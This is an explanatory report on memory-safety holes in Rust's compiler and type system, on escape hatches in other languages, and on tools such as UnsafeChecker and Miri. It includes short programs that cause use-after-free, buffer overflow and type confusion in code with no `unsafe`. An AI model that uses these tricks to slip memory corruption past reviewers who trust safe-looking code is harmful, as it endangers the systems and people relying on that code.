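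4. With these lifetimes, the first argument of `foo` would have the impossible type `&'static &'short ()`. But a function that accepts short-lived references can also accept long-lived ones. This rule, called contravariance, lets the compiler replace the underscore with `&'static &'static ()`, which is a legal type.
5. `bad` calls `f` with `UNIT`, which really is a permanent reference to a permanent reference, and with `x`. `foo` returns `x` unchanged, but its type now states that it is valid forever.

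The original report spelled out the type of `f`'s first argument as `&'static &'short ()`. The compiler now rejects that version because the type is impossible, but replacing the type with an underscore got past this check. Rust's developers later made the compiler reject the underscore version too, but only for function pointers that are not higher-ranked. A higher-ranked function pointer must work for every possible lifetime of some argument. The third argument, `&()`, only serves to make `f` higher-ranked.

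### Building memory errors on the hole

Since `bad` makes any reference permanent, a use after free takes only a few more lines:

```rust
let text: &'static String = {
    let name = String::from("xfy");
    bad(&name)
};
println!("{text}");
```

The program frees `name` at the closing brace. The borrow checker still accepts the last line because the type of `text` means that the string exists until the program ends. *rust memory vulnerability* (DefectingCat, 2024) contains a short program that does the same with code from cve-rs, a joke crate that uses this hole to cause various memory errors.

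The functions in cve-rs that correspond to `bad` and `foo` are called `expand` and `lifetime_translator`. The documentation of *cve-rs 0.7.0* states that all the bugs in the crate depend on this trick. They include a use after free, a buffer overflow, null references and a deliberate crash. The crate also sets a compiler option that makes any use of `unsafe` in its own source an error, so users can be sure that the bugs don't come from unsafe code in the crate.

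A buffer overflow is harder to produce than a use after free because Rust still checks every index against the length. The program has to create an object whose recorded size is wrong. cve-rs does this with a function called `transmute`, which reinterprets a value of one type as a value of another.

A permanent reference is enough to do that. Suppose an enum can hold either a string or three integers. A program takes a reference to the string inside it, makes the reference permanent with `bad`, and then stores three integers in the enum. Normally the borrow checker would reject the assignment because the reference is still in use. But a permanent reference is no longer tied to the enum's lifetime, so the assignment compiles. The program can then use the old reference to read the three integers as a string's address, capacity and length. The method `peek`, which Rust's `Cell` type deliberately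 lacks, would allow the same attack.

cve-rs uses `transmute` to make a `String` from any address, capacity and length. Rust does not guarantee the order in which a string stores these three numbers, so the crate has to find out. It converts the numbers 0, 1 and 2 into a string and then reads that string's address, capacity and length with the ordinary methods. If the capacity comes back as 0, for example, the capacity is stored first. The crate then arranges the real numbers in the right order and converts them.

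Ordinary method calls are enough to cause an overflow with a string like this. Suppose its address points to a 16-byte buffer but its capacity is set to 1,024. If the program appends 40 bytes, the capacity check passes and `String` writes 24 bytes past the end of the buffer.

RustSec's *cve-rs introduces memory vulnerabilities in safe Rust* (2025) is an informational advisory that classes the crate as unsound. It reasonably warns that the crate is a joke that nobody should ever use. It lists no patched version, and a new release of cve-rs could not fix the hole, which is in the compiler. A tool that checks a project's dependencies against RustSec's list would find cve-rs, but would miss a copy of its dozen or so essential lines in another crate.

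### Bugs in the borrow checker

The type system's rules, as the compiler applies them, are too weak to reject the program for issue 25860. The program for issue 160525 clearly violates the rules, but the borrow checker does not detect the violation.

Anthropic's model Claude found this bug during the work behind Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, the researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and the places where the proof failed pointed to bugs. This sketch follows Faisal's description of the program:

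```rust
let mut grid = [[Box::new(7)]];
let r = &mut grid[0][{ let [row] = grid; drop(row); 0 }];
println!("{r}");
```

`grid` is an array containing one row, which contains one boxed integer (an integer in its own heap allocation). The second line takes a mutable reference to the first element of that row. Square brackets may contain any code that produces a number, and the program must run that code before creating the reference. Here, the code moves the row out of `grid` and drops it, which frees the integer, before producing the index 0. The program then creates a reference to `grid[0][0]`, although the row is no longer there. The last line follows that reference to freed memory.

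The borrow checker should reject the second line, because a program may not borrow from a value it has moved. Faisal explains that the checker never connects the move inside the brackets with the borrow outside them. The Miri interpreter reports a use-after-free when it runs the program.

The issue dates from 4 August 2026. Contributors tested older compilers and found that the bug first appeared in a test build of 23 April 2019. That build enabled non-lexical lifetimes, the version of the borrow checker in which a borrow can end at its last use instead of at the end of a block. The issue was still open on 3 December 2026, though a contributor was working on a fix.

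Another reported bug arises from how the compiler orders its checks when an index contains code, as in the expression `x[1][{ x = y; 2 }]`. The compiled program first checks the index 1 against the length of `x`, which is 2. The code in the second pair of brackets then replaces `x` with `y`, which has only one element. The program then reads `x[1]` without repeating the check, so it reads outside the new slice. Like the program for issue 160525, it changes the data between selecting a row and using it.

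Few programmers would write such an index. A hole that jsnell, in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, reported on 13 October 2026 as issue 164250 needs nothing so odd. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, gives the shortest version, from a contributor called theemathas. With more descriptive names, it looks like this:

```rust
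struct Keeper<T: 'static>(Option<T>);

impl<T: 'static> Drop for Keeper<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) {}
}

fn main() {
    let name = String::new();
    let mut keeper = Keeper(None);
    keeper.0 = Some(&name);
}
```

The declaration of `Keeper` forbids short-lived references in its contents, and the clean-up code in `drop` may rely on that. The program creates an empty `Keeper` and then puts a reference to the local string `name` into it. The compiler checks that the types match, but not that the contents still meet the declaration's condition.

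Nothing bad happens in this version because `drop` is empty. In jsnell's program, `drop` saves the contents in a global list. The program then frees the string and prints the entry from the list, which appears as a row of X's. The X's belong to a string the program created later, which had probably reused the freed memory.

jsnell reproduced the bug in versions back to Rust 1.85. Another contributor, maxdexh, posted a variant that has compiled since Rust 1.4, from 2015. maxdexh also produced the fault without assigning to a field, by putting two values in an array, and suggested that the compiler generally skips lifetime conditions when it matches two types. If so, this is less a slip in the borrow checker than a gap in type checking, and a fix limited to field assignment would not be enough.

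### Wrong machine code

A program can also obey all of Rust's rules and still corrupt memory, if the compiler translates it incorrectly. Issue 107975 concerns the comparison of addresses:

```rust
let a = { let v = 0u8; &v as *const u8 as usize };
let b = { let v = 0u8; &v as *const u8 as usize };
let i = b - a;
assert_ne!(i, 0);
```

The first two lines each create a one-byte variable, record its address as an integer and let the variable go out of scope. This is safe because the program never reads through the addresses. The two variables never exist at the same time, so the compiler may give both the same address. In that case, `i` is 0 and the assertion on the last line should stop the program.

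With optimisation on, the assertion passes. The optimiser assumes that two different variables have different addresses and concludes that `i` cannot be 0. It removes the assertion, but the subtraction still produces 0.

To turn this into a memory error, the program uses an array of `RefCell`s, which count the references to their contents. The first cell contains a boxed value. The program takes a shared reference to the contents of cell `i`, which is the first cell because `i` is really 0. It then requests mutable access to cell 0, which should cause a panic because the contents are already referenced. But the optimiser treats cell `i` and cell 0 as different cells, so it ignores the shared reference and the program does not panic. The program then replaces the contents of the cell, which frees the boxed value while the shared reference still points to it.

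The bug comes from a faulty assumption in LLVM, which C and C++ compilers also use, so Rust's developers depend on another project for a proper fix. No improvement to the borrow checker could catch the bug, because the source code contains no mistake. Miri cannot show it either, because it interprets the program without the optimiser.

### Why known holes stay open

Rust's main attraction is safety, yet a known soundness hole has remained open for ten years. In *Project Zero*, the Rust Project explains that simple fixes for the open type-system bugs would also break valid programs.

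Issue 25860 shows the difficulty. The compiler could close it by refusing to convert any function that takes nested references into a function pointer. But that would also reject this harmless code:

```rust
fn is_short(s: &&str) -> bool {
    s.len() < 5
}
let f: fn(&&str) -> bool = is_short;
```

Like `foo`, `is_short` takes a reference to a reference, so its signature implies a condition on two lifetimes. Dropping the condition is harmless here because the function returns only a Boolean. Requiring programmers to write out every such condition would break much existing code, which relies on the compiler to infer them.

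A proper fix would keep the condition in the type of the function pointer. A reply in *Soundness Concern*, a thread on the Rust users' forum, describes how this would work. For the two-argument version of `foo`, the compiler would record the type as:

```rust
for<'a, 'b: 'a> fn(&'a &'b (), &'b T) -> &'a T
```

The `for` lists the lifetimes a caller may choose, and `'b: 'a` means that `'b` must last at least as long as `'a`. Choosing `'static` for `'a` and a short lifetime for `'b` would violate this condition, so the compiler could reject `bad` and still accept `is_short`. But Rust's type system cannot yet represent a condition in that position.

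Even a correct fix may break programs whose authors don't know they depend on the hole. The Rust Project wants to introduce such changes with warnings first, so that authors can repair their crates before the compiler rejects them. The borrow checker can currently only accept or reject a program, so the project also plans to let the compiler turn some new borrowing errors into warnings for a transitional period.

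### Project Zero and the new trait solver

Project Zero, the Rust Project's plan for closing the holes in the type system, has four steps:

1. Finish the next-generation trait solver and make it part of the stable compiler.
2. Fix the bugs that do not depend on other work. Some are small, such as an error in checking what closures return. Others need redesign, including one that undermines `Pin`, a library type meant to guarantee that a value stays at the same address.
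3. Allow lifetime conditions in types such as the function pointer above. This should close issue 25860 and several related holes.
4. Write a formal specification of what the trait solver should do, so that developers can find mistakes before they release them.

Nearly everything depends on the trait solver, the part of the compiler that decides whether a type meets the requirements stated in the code. *Rust's next-generation trait solver* (Alden, 2026) explains it with the trait `Clone`, which marks types whose values a program can duplicate. A vector is `Clone` if its elements are, so to decide whether a vector of some type `Foo` is `Clone`, the solver has to decide whether `Foo` is, and that may depend on further types.

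The old solver follows such a chain until no requirements are left. If the chain leads back to its starting point, the solver reports an error, even when the circular definition is harmless. The new solver stores a provisional "yes" for the original requirement before it follows the chain. If only provisional answers remain at the end, it accepts them. If some requirement fails, it discards every answer that relied on the assumption. Mistakes in this logic could create soundness holes. As of March 2026, the developers allowed circular reasoning for only a few built-in traits, such as `Send`.

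The new trait solver has taken nearly four years to build. In *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly*, lcnr (2026) calls it the largest single change to the compiler since Rust's first release and says it fixes more than 200 reported issues. It does not fix issue 25860. According to lcnr, replacing the old solver makes it possible to fix the remaining holes in the type system, but developers still have to write those fixes.

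The change also stops some existing programs from compiling, mostly because they relied on incorrect type inference. The affected crates include the popular game engine bevy. This is considerable disruption for a step that leaves the best-known hole open, but the change also speeds up compilation of some crates and provides the basis for several new language features.

Stable Rust has used the new solver since version 1.84, but only to check that two implementations of a trait do not overlap (Rust Project, *Stabilize the next-generation trait solver*). The nightly version, which is rebuilt every day for testing, has used it for everything since 22 August 2026. Hexcat's *Monthly updates* (2026), from a company that employs several of the compiler's developers, reported a proposal to do the same in stable Rust 1.101. By mid-November the responsible teams had approved the proposal, but the target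 had moved to 1.102. The newest stable release was then 1.100.0, dated 12 November in the community newsletter This Week in Rust (2026), so stable users still had the old solver for everything except the overlap check.

Work on the lifetime conditions is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Hexcat's developers were still implementing the feature. They had improved a tool for writing its tests and were working out how to merge the new way of recording lifetime conditions with the compiler's current one. The Rust Project lists the check that would close issue 25860 only under "Future", with no year.

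A new borrow checker, Polonius Alpha, has been running on nightly since August. It is mainly meant to accept valid programs that the existing checker rejects (Nethercote, 2026, *How to speed up the Rust compiler in September 2026*).

Faisal reports around 178 open soundness issues in early December 2026. They vary in severity, so the count does not measure danger. One report may describe a hole that anybody can use in eight lines, and another a fault that appears only with an unusual combination of features. Even if Project Zero succeeded, it would leave code-generation bugs such as issue 107975 open, because it covers only the type system.

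The list is also incomplete. Claude found several dozen problems with Rust's type safety, some of which the developers have already fixed. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked experienced Rust programmers to confirm the nested-array program before reporting it. More candidates were still waiting to be checked this way, because the researchers did not want to flood the Project with poor reports. The number of open issues may therefore rise even as the developers fix old ones.

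### Are the holes too contrived to matter?

*Soundness Concern* describes a team of five that was choosing between Rust and C++ for a large, long-lived project. Some members were uneasy that issue 25860 had been open for a decade. Nearly everyone who replied thought the worry was misplaced.

Their main argument was that nobody is known to have run into the hole by accident. Triggering it requires nested references, an implied condition, a conversion between function types and contravariance, all in the same few lines. One reply said that a programmer with lifetimes that complicated would normally write the conditions out, which closes the hole. Several people pointed out that the team's C libraries were much more likely to cause memory errors. The 213 bugs that researchers found in bindings to foreign code support that claim, and C++ has no safe subset for a compiler bug to undermine.

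The evidence is limited, as another reply acknowledged, because nobody can search all existing code for accidental uses. If a reliable detector for the hole existed, it would already be part of the compiler. But the hole is as old as stable Rust, and ten years without a known accident is good evidence that accidents are very rare.

That conclusion applies to issue 25860 and may not hold for the other holes. One person in the thread expected some of them to be more likely to occur by chance, for example in complicated generic code, though still unlikely. Issue 164250 is a better test because its program is so simple. On a Russian forum, shdown (2026) remarked in *В Rust borrow checker обнаружены ошибки, существовавшие 11 лет* that earlier holes had required much more contorted code to get past the compiler.

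Rust's developers gave issue 164250 a high priority but not the highest. Owen quotes their reason, that a bug nobody found in 11 years "cannot actually be that easy to hit". They also noted that exploiting it takes "an intentionally malicious `Drop` implementation", since ordinary clean-up code closes a file or frees a buffer and has no reason to save a reference in a global list. Their reasoning is convincing about the risk of triggering the bug by accident. A programmer could easily write the faulty assignment by mistake, but the program misbehaves only if the clean-up code also keeps the reference.

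This reasoning does not apply to someone who writes contrived code on purpose. Owen mentions services that compile and run Rust from strangers, and reviewers who treat the absence of `unsafe` as proof that code cannot touch other memory. The usual reply, which one person in the thread also gave, is that safe Rust was never meant to be a sandbox. It is meant to catch mistakes by trusted programmers, and safe code can start any program on the machine without an exploit. This is a good reason to put strangers' code in a real sandbox. It does not help the reviewer much, because a call that starts another program is visible in the source, while `bad` looks like pointless manipulation of lifetimes.

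The Rust Project wants to fix even the most obscure holes because it expects that one of them will probably be used in an exploit if they stay open. It worries about both the exposed systems and Rust's reputation. No such exploit is known, so the prediction is hard to test. But holes have become easier to find. Issue 160525 went unnoticed for more than seven years until researchers used a language model to look for bugs of this kind, and attackers can run similar searches without reporting what they find. The age of past holes is therefore a less reliable guide than it used to be to how long the next one will stay hidden.

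## Escape hatches in Go, Java, C#, Swift and functional languages

Other memory-safe languages also let programmers bypass the usual checks, mostly to call C or to make a program faster. Such a feature is called an escape hatch, and Rust's is the `unsafe` keyword. How much an escape hatch helps a reviewer depends on whether the source code marks each use, whether a text search finds the marks, whether programmers must state the conditions for safe use, and whether the mark passes to the callers of a function that uses the hatch.

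### Go's unsafe package and its data races

Go's escape hatch is the `unsafe` package. Programs can use its `Pointer` type to convert a pointer to one type into a pointer to another, with no check that the memory fits. Any file that uses the package must import `"unsafe"`, which makes these files easy to find. The package's documentation lists the conversions that Go allows, but programmers don't have to explain why their code complies, and a function that uses `unsafe` looks like any other to its callers. Calls to C need a different import, `"C"`, so a reviewer has to search for both.

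A Go program can corrupt memory without either import. Jung (2025), in *There is no memory safety without thread safety*, demonstrates this with a program much like the following:

```go
type Value interface{ read() int }

type Number struct{ n int }
type Ref struct{ p *int }

func (v *Number) read() int { return v.n }
func (v *Ref) read() int    { return *v.p }

var shared Value = &Number{42}
```

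`Value` is an interface, so `shared` can hold anything that has a `read` method. Go stores such a variable as two pointers, one to the data and one to a table of methods for the data's type. Suppose one thread keeps calling `shared.read()` while another keeps replacing the contents of `shared`, first with a `Ref` and then with a `Number` again. Each replacement takes two separate writes:

| Moment | Method table | Data |
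|---|---|---|
| Before | `Number` | the number 42 |
| After the first write | `Ref` | the number 42 |
| After the second write | `Ref` | a pointer to an integer |

If the first thread reads `shared` between the two writes, it runs the `read` method of `Ref` on a `Number`, which treats the 42 as a pointer. Jung's program soon crashes trying to read address 0x2a, which is 42 in hexadecimal. With a different number it would read a different address, and a method that wrote through the pointer could overwrite memory of the programmer's choice.

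Slices, which are Go's views of arrays, have the same weakness. A slice consists of a pointer, a length and a capacity. If one thread replaces a slice of 1,000 elements with a slice of two, another thread may read the new pointer together with the old length. An access to element 500 then passes the bounds check and reads far outside the array.

Java also permits data races, but they cannot break type safety. A Java reference is a single pointer, and the object it points to records its own class, so a race cannot pair a pointer with the wrong class. The program may read an outdated value or a null, but never a number in place of an object.

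Jung concludes that it makes little sense to separate memory safety from thread safety. A language can ensure that data races never break memory safety, as Java, C#, OCaml and JavaScript do, though this prevents some compiler optimisations. Or its type system can rule out most races, as in Rust and, more recently, Swift. Go does neither, so Jung does not consider it strictly memory-safe.

On Hacker News, pizlonator objected that Java and Fil-C, a memory-safe version of C, both allow races and are still memory-safe, and glowcoil replied that Jung's article covers Java. They disagree mostly about what "thread safety" means. If it means having no races, Java disproves Jung's title. Jung uses it to mean that races cannot break the language's own guarantees, and Java meets that condition. There is less disagreement about Go. In an exchange with dwattttt, pizlonator accepted that Go fails Jung's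 test but added that memory safety is a matter of degree. Jung agrees, and places Go much closer to safe languages than to C.

*Updating the Go Memory Model* rejects the view that any data race in Go makes the whole program's behaviour undefined, as it does in C and C++. Most races in Go have a limited number of outcomes. Some have no such limit, but Jung points out that this appears only in a later section of Go's documentation.

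Go's built-in race detector quickly finds the fault in Jung's program. However, it checks only the code that a test runs, and Double Free Dev's *Go's race detector has a mutex blind spot* describes a race it can miss even in code that has run. fweimer, another Hacker News commenter, thinks Go's developers could limit the damage without changing the language if they accepted slower programs, and expects them to do so once somebody uses a race to take over a well-known Go application and publishes the result.

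### Java's staged restrictions

Java's best-known escape hatch is the class `sun.misc.Unsafe`. According to *JEP 498* (Pressler and Buckley, 2024), Java's developers added it in 2002 for use inside the standard library, where they expected callers to check everything first. Of its 87 methods, 79 access memory. The developers had no way to stop other programmers from using it, and library authors adopted it for speed, for example to read an array element without a bounds check.

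The class name is easy to search for, but most Java programmers use the class only indirectly, through libraries whose method signatures do not show it.

Calls to C have a similar problem. OpenJDK's *JEP 472* (2023) describes a C function that receives an integer from Java, treats it as an address and stores a 3 there. The write may crash the Java virtual machine long after the function has returned. C code can also change the text of a Java string, even though Java guarantees that strings never change.

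Java's developers are restricting both hatches in stages. Java 23 introduced compile-time warnings for the memory methods of `Unsafe`, and Java 24 added a warning when a running program first calls one. They plan to make the methods throw an exception in Java 26 or later, and to remove them in a subsequent version. Since Java 24, loading a C library through Java's older interface has also produced a warning unless the application has permission, and a future version will throw an exception instead.

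Neither hatch has reached the exception stage. Java 27 came out on 15 September 2026, according to HappyCoders' *Java 27 Features (with Examples)*. InfoQ (2026) lists its nine features and the six then planned for Java 28, and none of them moves either hatch to that stage. Such changes can take years. According to *JEP 500* (Buckley, 2026), an earlier restriction on the standard library's internal classes began with warnings in Java 9, and Java 16 began refusing access.

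Library authors are one reason for the slow pace. According to a report on OpenJDK's bug tracker, the replacement for some `Unsafe` methods has existed only since Java 22. A library that supports older versions therefore cannot act on the warning, and its users may switch the warning off.

In Java, the application's developer gives a library permission to call C with a launch option such as `--enable-native-access=M1`, where `M1` is a module. A library cannot give itself this permission. Whoever runs the program can see from the option which modules may load C code, but not which functions use it or what those functions require.

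### The redesign of unsafe in C#

C# has had an `unsafe` keyword since its first version, and the compiler rejects it unless the project's settings allow it. But the keyword covers pointers, and there are other ways to access arbitrary memory. This line compiles without it:

```csharp
byte b = Marshal.ReadByte((IntPtr)0x41414141, 0);
```

`ReadByte` returns the byte at whatever address it receives. Callers would need the `unsafe` keyword if its signature contained an ordinary pointer type, but it takes an `IntPtr`, which counts as an integer. Microsoft's *Improving C# Memory Safety* (2026) describes this as pointer smuggling. The method's declaration includes `unsafe`, but under the existing rules that only allows pointers inside the method and places no duty on callers. Programmers are expected to know that the library classes `Marshal` and `Unsafe` need care.

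Microsoft is now redesigning C#'s `unsafe` keyword to work much as it does in Rust. If a method has `unsafe` in its signature, the compiler will reject any call to it outside an `unsafe` block. The method's author should describe the conditions for calling it safely in a `<safety>` comment, and a code analyser will report missing comments. Anyone who declares a foreign function will have to mark it `safe` or `unsafe`. The design also includes unsafe fields, which Rust's developers are still debating.

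Microsoft released C# 15 with .NET 11 on 10 November 2026. C# 15 contains an early version of the new rules, which programmers have to switch on. Microsoft's *Explore new features available in C# 15 preview* (2026) warns that the design may change before C# 16.

Microsoft argues that a team which forbids unsafe code will be able to audit memory safety by checking one project setting instead of reading every change, including changes written by AI agents. This is an advantage for the team's own source code, but the setting does not cover the packages the project uses, whose safe-looking methods may be unsound. In packages built under the old rules, the compiler also recognises unsafe methods only by the pointer types in their signatures, so it would miss a method like the old `ReadByte`.

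### Swift's strict mode

By default, Swift marks dangerous features through their names, such as `UnsafeMutablePointer` and `unsafeBitCast`. This works fairly well except when a program calls C. In *Optional Strict Memory Safety for Swift*, the Swift Language Steering Group gives the example of `memcpy(&to, &from, numBytes)`, which copies bytes without checking the size or type of either variable. The unsafe pointer types appear only in the declaration of `memcpy`, so searching the caller's code for "unsafe" finds nothing.

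Swift's developers accepted a stricter mode in 2025, after a review that McCall, in *SE-0458*, describes as strongly positive about the basic idea. *Swift 6.2 Released* lists the mode as a new feature. In this mode, the compiler warns about every unacknowledged use of an unsafe construct, including any call to a function with an unsafe type in its signature, so it flags the `memcpy` call until the programmer writes `unsafe` in front of it. If a function handles the danger internally, the programmer can mark it `@safe` so that calls to it don't trigger these warnings.

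The mode is optional, which people on the Swift forum disagreed about. One programmer argued that most projects would want it and that Swift should follow Rust. Another asked for a delay, saying that Swift's new concurrency rules had already exhausted its users. The person who announced the Swift Language Steering Group's acceptance of the plan emphasised, in a personal remark, that under the plan no future language mode is expected to turn on strict checking. Apple has since presented a `@diagnose` attribute that can turn on the checks for a single function.

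### Haskell and OCaml

In Haskell, a function's type normally shows whether it can have side effects, such as writing to a file. `unsafePerformIO` hides those effects, and `unsafeCoerce` treats a value of any type as a value of any other. Both names are easy to find in source code, but a function's type doesn't show whether the function uses them.

`unsafePerformIO` looks less dangerous, but it can do the same damage:

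```haskell
cell :: IORef [a]
cell = unsafePerformIO (newIORef [])
```

This creates a mutable cell that contains an empty list. The `a` can stand for a different type at each use of `cell`, so a program can store a list of integers and read it back as a list of functions. Without `unsafePerformIO`, the type checker would give the cell's contents a single type.

GHC, the main Haskell compiler, supports a restricted form of the language called Safe Haskell. A module marked `Safe` cannot import `unsafeCoerce` or `unsafePerformIO`, and may import only modules that the compiler considers safe or that their authors have marked `Trustworthy`. The `Trustworthy` label works like a safe Rust function around an unsafe block, except that it covers a whole module. Users can also choose which packages' `Trustworthy` labels to accept. But a `Safe` module can still call a C function if its declared type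 allows side effects, so it can import C's `memset` and overwrite memory.

OCaml's equivalent of `unsafeCoerce` is `Obj.magic`. OCaml programs do not keep full type information while they run, so if a program converts the integer 5 to a string this way and prints it, the program uses the integer's bits as an address. A search for `Obj` can miss the conversion, because anyone can define it under another name:

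```ocaml
external convert : 'a -> 'b = "%identity"
```

The `external` keyword normally declares a C function. Here it selects a built-in operation that returns its argument unchanged, and the compiler accepts the declared type without checking it. A reviewer therefore has to search for `external` as well. OCaml's function for loading stored data also does not check that the data has the type the program expects.

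The following table compares the languages on the four questions:

| Language | Is each use marked? | Does a search find it? | Must conditions be stated? | Does the mark reach callers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Yes | Yes | By convention, with a tool to check | Yes, up to a safe wrapper |
| Go | Once per file | Yes, except data races | No | No |
| Java | By name | Yes, if the search includes libraries | No | No, but the application must permit C code |
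| C#, old rules | Pointers only | Only with a list of library methods | No | Only through pointer types |
| C#, new rules | Yes | Yes | By convention, with a tool to check | Yes, up to a safe wrapper |
| Swift, default | By name | Not for some C calls | No | No |
| Swift, strict | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as warnings |
| Haskell | By name | Yes | No | Only to modules marked `Safe` |
| OCaml | By name | Only if it includes `external` | No | No |

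No compiler in the table checks whether the stated conditions are correct. The comment in Linux's Binder driver stated its condition clearly but was wrong.

### When an unsound type system does not corrupt memory

A type system is sound if every value in a running program has the type that the compiler worked out for it. Java's is not. Amin and Tate showed this in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (2016) with a short program that turns any type into any other without a cast or an escape hatch. Here it is with simpler names:

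```java
class Test {
    static class Limit<A, B extends A> {}

    static class Caster<A> {
        <B extends A> A up(Limit<A, B> proof, B value) {
            return value;
        }
    }

    static <T, U> U convert(T value) {
        Limit<U, ? super T> proof = null;
        return new Caster<U>().up(proof, value);
    }

    public static void main(String[] args) {
        String s = Test.<Integer, String>convert(0);
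    }
}
```

`B extends A` means that every `B` is also an `A`, so `up` can safely return a `B` as an `A`. In the type of `proof`, the question mark stands for an unnamed type, and `? super T` means that every `T` belongs to it. The declaration of `Limit` also requires everything in that type to be a `U`. Together, these conditions imply that every `T` is a `U`.

In `main`, `T` is `Integer` and `U` is `String`. No type contains all integers and only strings, so nobody could create a real `Limit` object of this type. But Java allows `null` for any object type, so the compiler accepts `null` as `proof`, treats the impossible type as if it existed, and lets `up` return the integer 0 as a string.

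The bug resembles Rust's issue 25860. In both programs, the compiler accepts a false condition because an argument's type implies it, and the function never uses that argument. Rust discards lifetimes during compilation, so the running program cannot detect that a reference has expired. In Java, however, every object records its class, and the compiler inserts a check in `main` that the result of `convert` is a string. The result is an integer, so the program throws an exception before anything can read it as text.

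A program can also put the integer into a list of strings without triggering the check. The program may then fail hours later, when another part of it takes the integer out to use as a string. That bug would be hard to trace, but it doesn't break memory safety, because the code that handles the list in the meantime treats its elements as plain objects, and an integer is one.

Type soundness and memory safety are therefore separate properties. Java is not type-sound in this case, but it is still memory-safe because the virtual machine does not rely on the compiler's conclusions about generic types such as `Limit<A, B>`. Ordinary Python code is also memory-safe, although Python has no compulsory compile-time type checking. But run-time checks protect memory only if they are present wherever the compiler might be wrong. If Java's designers removed the check in `main` because the compiler had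 already "proved" that the result was a string, the program would read an integer's memory as a string.

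## Scanners, interpreters and sanitizers for unsafe code

A compiled Rust program keeps its bounds checks but has nothing like Java's record of each object's class, so it can corrupt memory undetected. Programmers need separate tools to find faults in unsafe code. Some examine the code without running it, and others run it with extra checks that slow it down.

### Counting unsafe code

The simplest tool is cargo-geiger, which counts the unsafe functions, expressions and trait implementations in each of a project's dependencies. A team choosing between two libraries can use the counts to see which would take longer to review.

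The count does not show whether the code is correct. The unsound function `read_at` and the repaired version, which checks the index first, each contain one unsafe block, so they get the same count. The method `grow_by_two` corrupts an array's recorded length but adds nothing to the count because it is safe code.

### Rudra and the search for patterns

Rudra is a static analyser, a tool that examines a program without running it. It searches unsafe code for patterns that are often bugs. Bae, who reported the 2026 findings in the standard library, published it with several colleagues in 2021.

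In one pattern, unsafe code makes data temporarily invalid and then calls a function that the library's user supplies, as in `replace_with`. In another, it declares a type thread-safe without placing any condition on the type's contents, as in `unsafe impl<T> Send for Parcel<T>`.

Rudra can check for these patterns quickly because it does not work out what values the program computes, but this also means it cannot tell whether an index is within bounds. The paper introducing UnsafeChecker, a newer analyser, tested both tools on 53 known bugs from RustSec's database. Rudra found 11 of them and raised no false alarms, but it missed all 25 bugs that involved out-of-bounds access. The test was somewhat unfair to Rudra because it left out false `Send` and `Sync` promises, which UnsafeChecker cannot detect.

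Rudra also shows its age. Of about 10,000 crates that the researchers examined, it could compile and analyse only 2,892.

### How UnsafeChecker works

UnsafeChecker follows a function step by step and records three kinds of facts about its data:

- **Ownership:** which variable has to free which memory, and whether two variables both claim the same memory.
- **Validity:** whether an object is live, uninitialised, moved or already freed.
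- **Layout:** how much memory lies behind a pointer, how far into it the pointer may have advanced, and whether the pointer is aligned and non-null.

It found a double free in `doubly`, a crate that provides a linked list. Here is a simplified version of the method that removes the last element:

```rust
pub fn pop_back(&mut self) -> Option<T> {
    // (return None if the list is empty)
    unsafe {
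        let value = ptr::read(&(*self.last).value);
        let node = Box::from_raw(self.last);
        // (unlink the node from the list)
        drop(node);
        Some(value)
    }
}
```

Suppose the list contains strings. After `ptr::read`, both `value` and the node own the same text, and UnsafeChecker records the shared ownership. Dropping the node drops the string inside it, which frees the text. UnsafeChecker then marks the text as freed for every owner, including `value`. The method still returns `value`, so the caller will free the text again.

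UnsafeChecker can find such a bug without a test program. It treats a public function's arguments as unknown, so it can warn about an unchecked index even if every existing caller passes a valid one. It found such a hole in the crate `wrflib`, whose functions added an offset to a pointer without checking it properly.

UnsafeChecker's analysis has to approximate. If one branch of a function initialises a variable and another does not, the tool keeps both possibilities after the branches rejoin and warns about a later read. It follows calls three levels deep by default. For deeper calls, and for calls to functions written in C, it assumes the called function may have changed any data that function could reach and modify.

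These approximations cause many false alarms. On the 53 known bugs, UnsafeChecker raised 124 alerts, of which 64 were correct (51.6% precision). About half of the 60 false alarms came from the layout facts, for example when a program computed an index with bitwise operations that the analysis could not follow. Another 21 concerned validity, often because branches rejoined.

The 64 correct alerts covered 36 of the 53 bugs, a recall of 67.9%. UnsafeChecker missed most of the others because it does not model the behaviour of some library functions or cannot reason precisely enough about numbers, loops or array elements. Recall is probably lower on real crates. The 53 bugs exclude some logic errors, such as an index that no longer matches the data, and all bugs that involve foreign code. Each vulnerable crate was also cut down to a small library containing the faulty code, which makes the analysis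 easier.

### What the figures mean for a reviewer

On the benchmark, a reviewer would have to read 124 alerts to find 36 bugs, about 3.4 alerts per bug, and would still miss 17.

The scan of the crates.io registry took more work per bug. UnsafeChecker raised 1,736 distinct warnings in the sample that yielded the 114 confirmed bugs, or about 15 per bug. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each warning, the sample would take 434 hours, or almost four hours per bug.

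The share of correct warnings may be higher than one in 15, because the researchers counted a bug only if they could write a program that triggered it in Miri, and they did not classify all the other warnings. But the 114 bugs include five memory leaks, which are not undefined behaviour. Developers or RustSec experts have confirmed 45 of the bugs, and developers have fixed 27.

A team that wants to use a particular crate needs to know how far to trust a scan that finds nothing. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 similar crates contain a bug. At 68% recall, the scanner raises no warning for 32 of those 100. If it also raises none for 800 of the 900 sound crates, then 832 crates pass and 32 of them have a bug. A clean scan therefore lowers the risk that a crate has a bug from 10% to about 4%. This estimate assumes the bugs are accidental. A malicious author could run the scanner before publishing and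 choose a bug it misses.

UnsafeChecker analysed `meilisearch`, a search engine with about 245,000 lines of code, in under five minutes. Reviewing the results takes most of the time, so a tool with fewer false alarms would save reviewers more time than a faster one.

### How Miri runs a program

Miri avoids most false alarms by checking what a program does as it runs. It interprets MIR, an intermediate form from which the compiler normally produces machine code. Jung and colleagues, who develop Miri, turn off the optimisations that the compiler usually applies to MIR, because these could remove a faulty operation before Miri reaches it.

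For every byte of the program's memory, Miri records whether the program has initialised it. A pointer in Miri has an address and a label for the allocation it came from. The label stays with the pointer when the program does arithmetic on it or stores it in memory. At each access, Miri checks that:

- the allocation still exists;
- the access lies entirely inside it;
- the address is correctly aligned;
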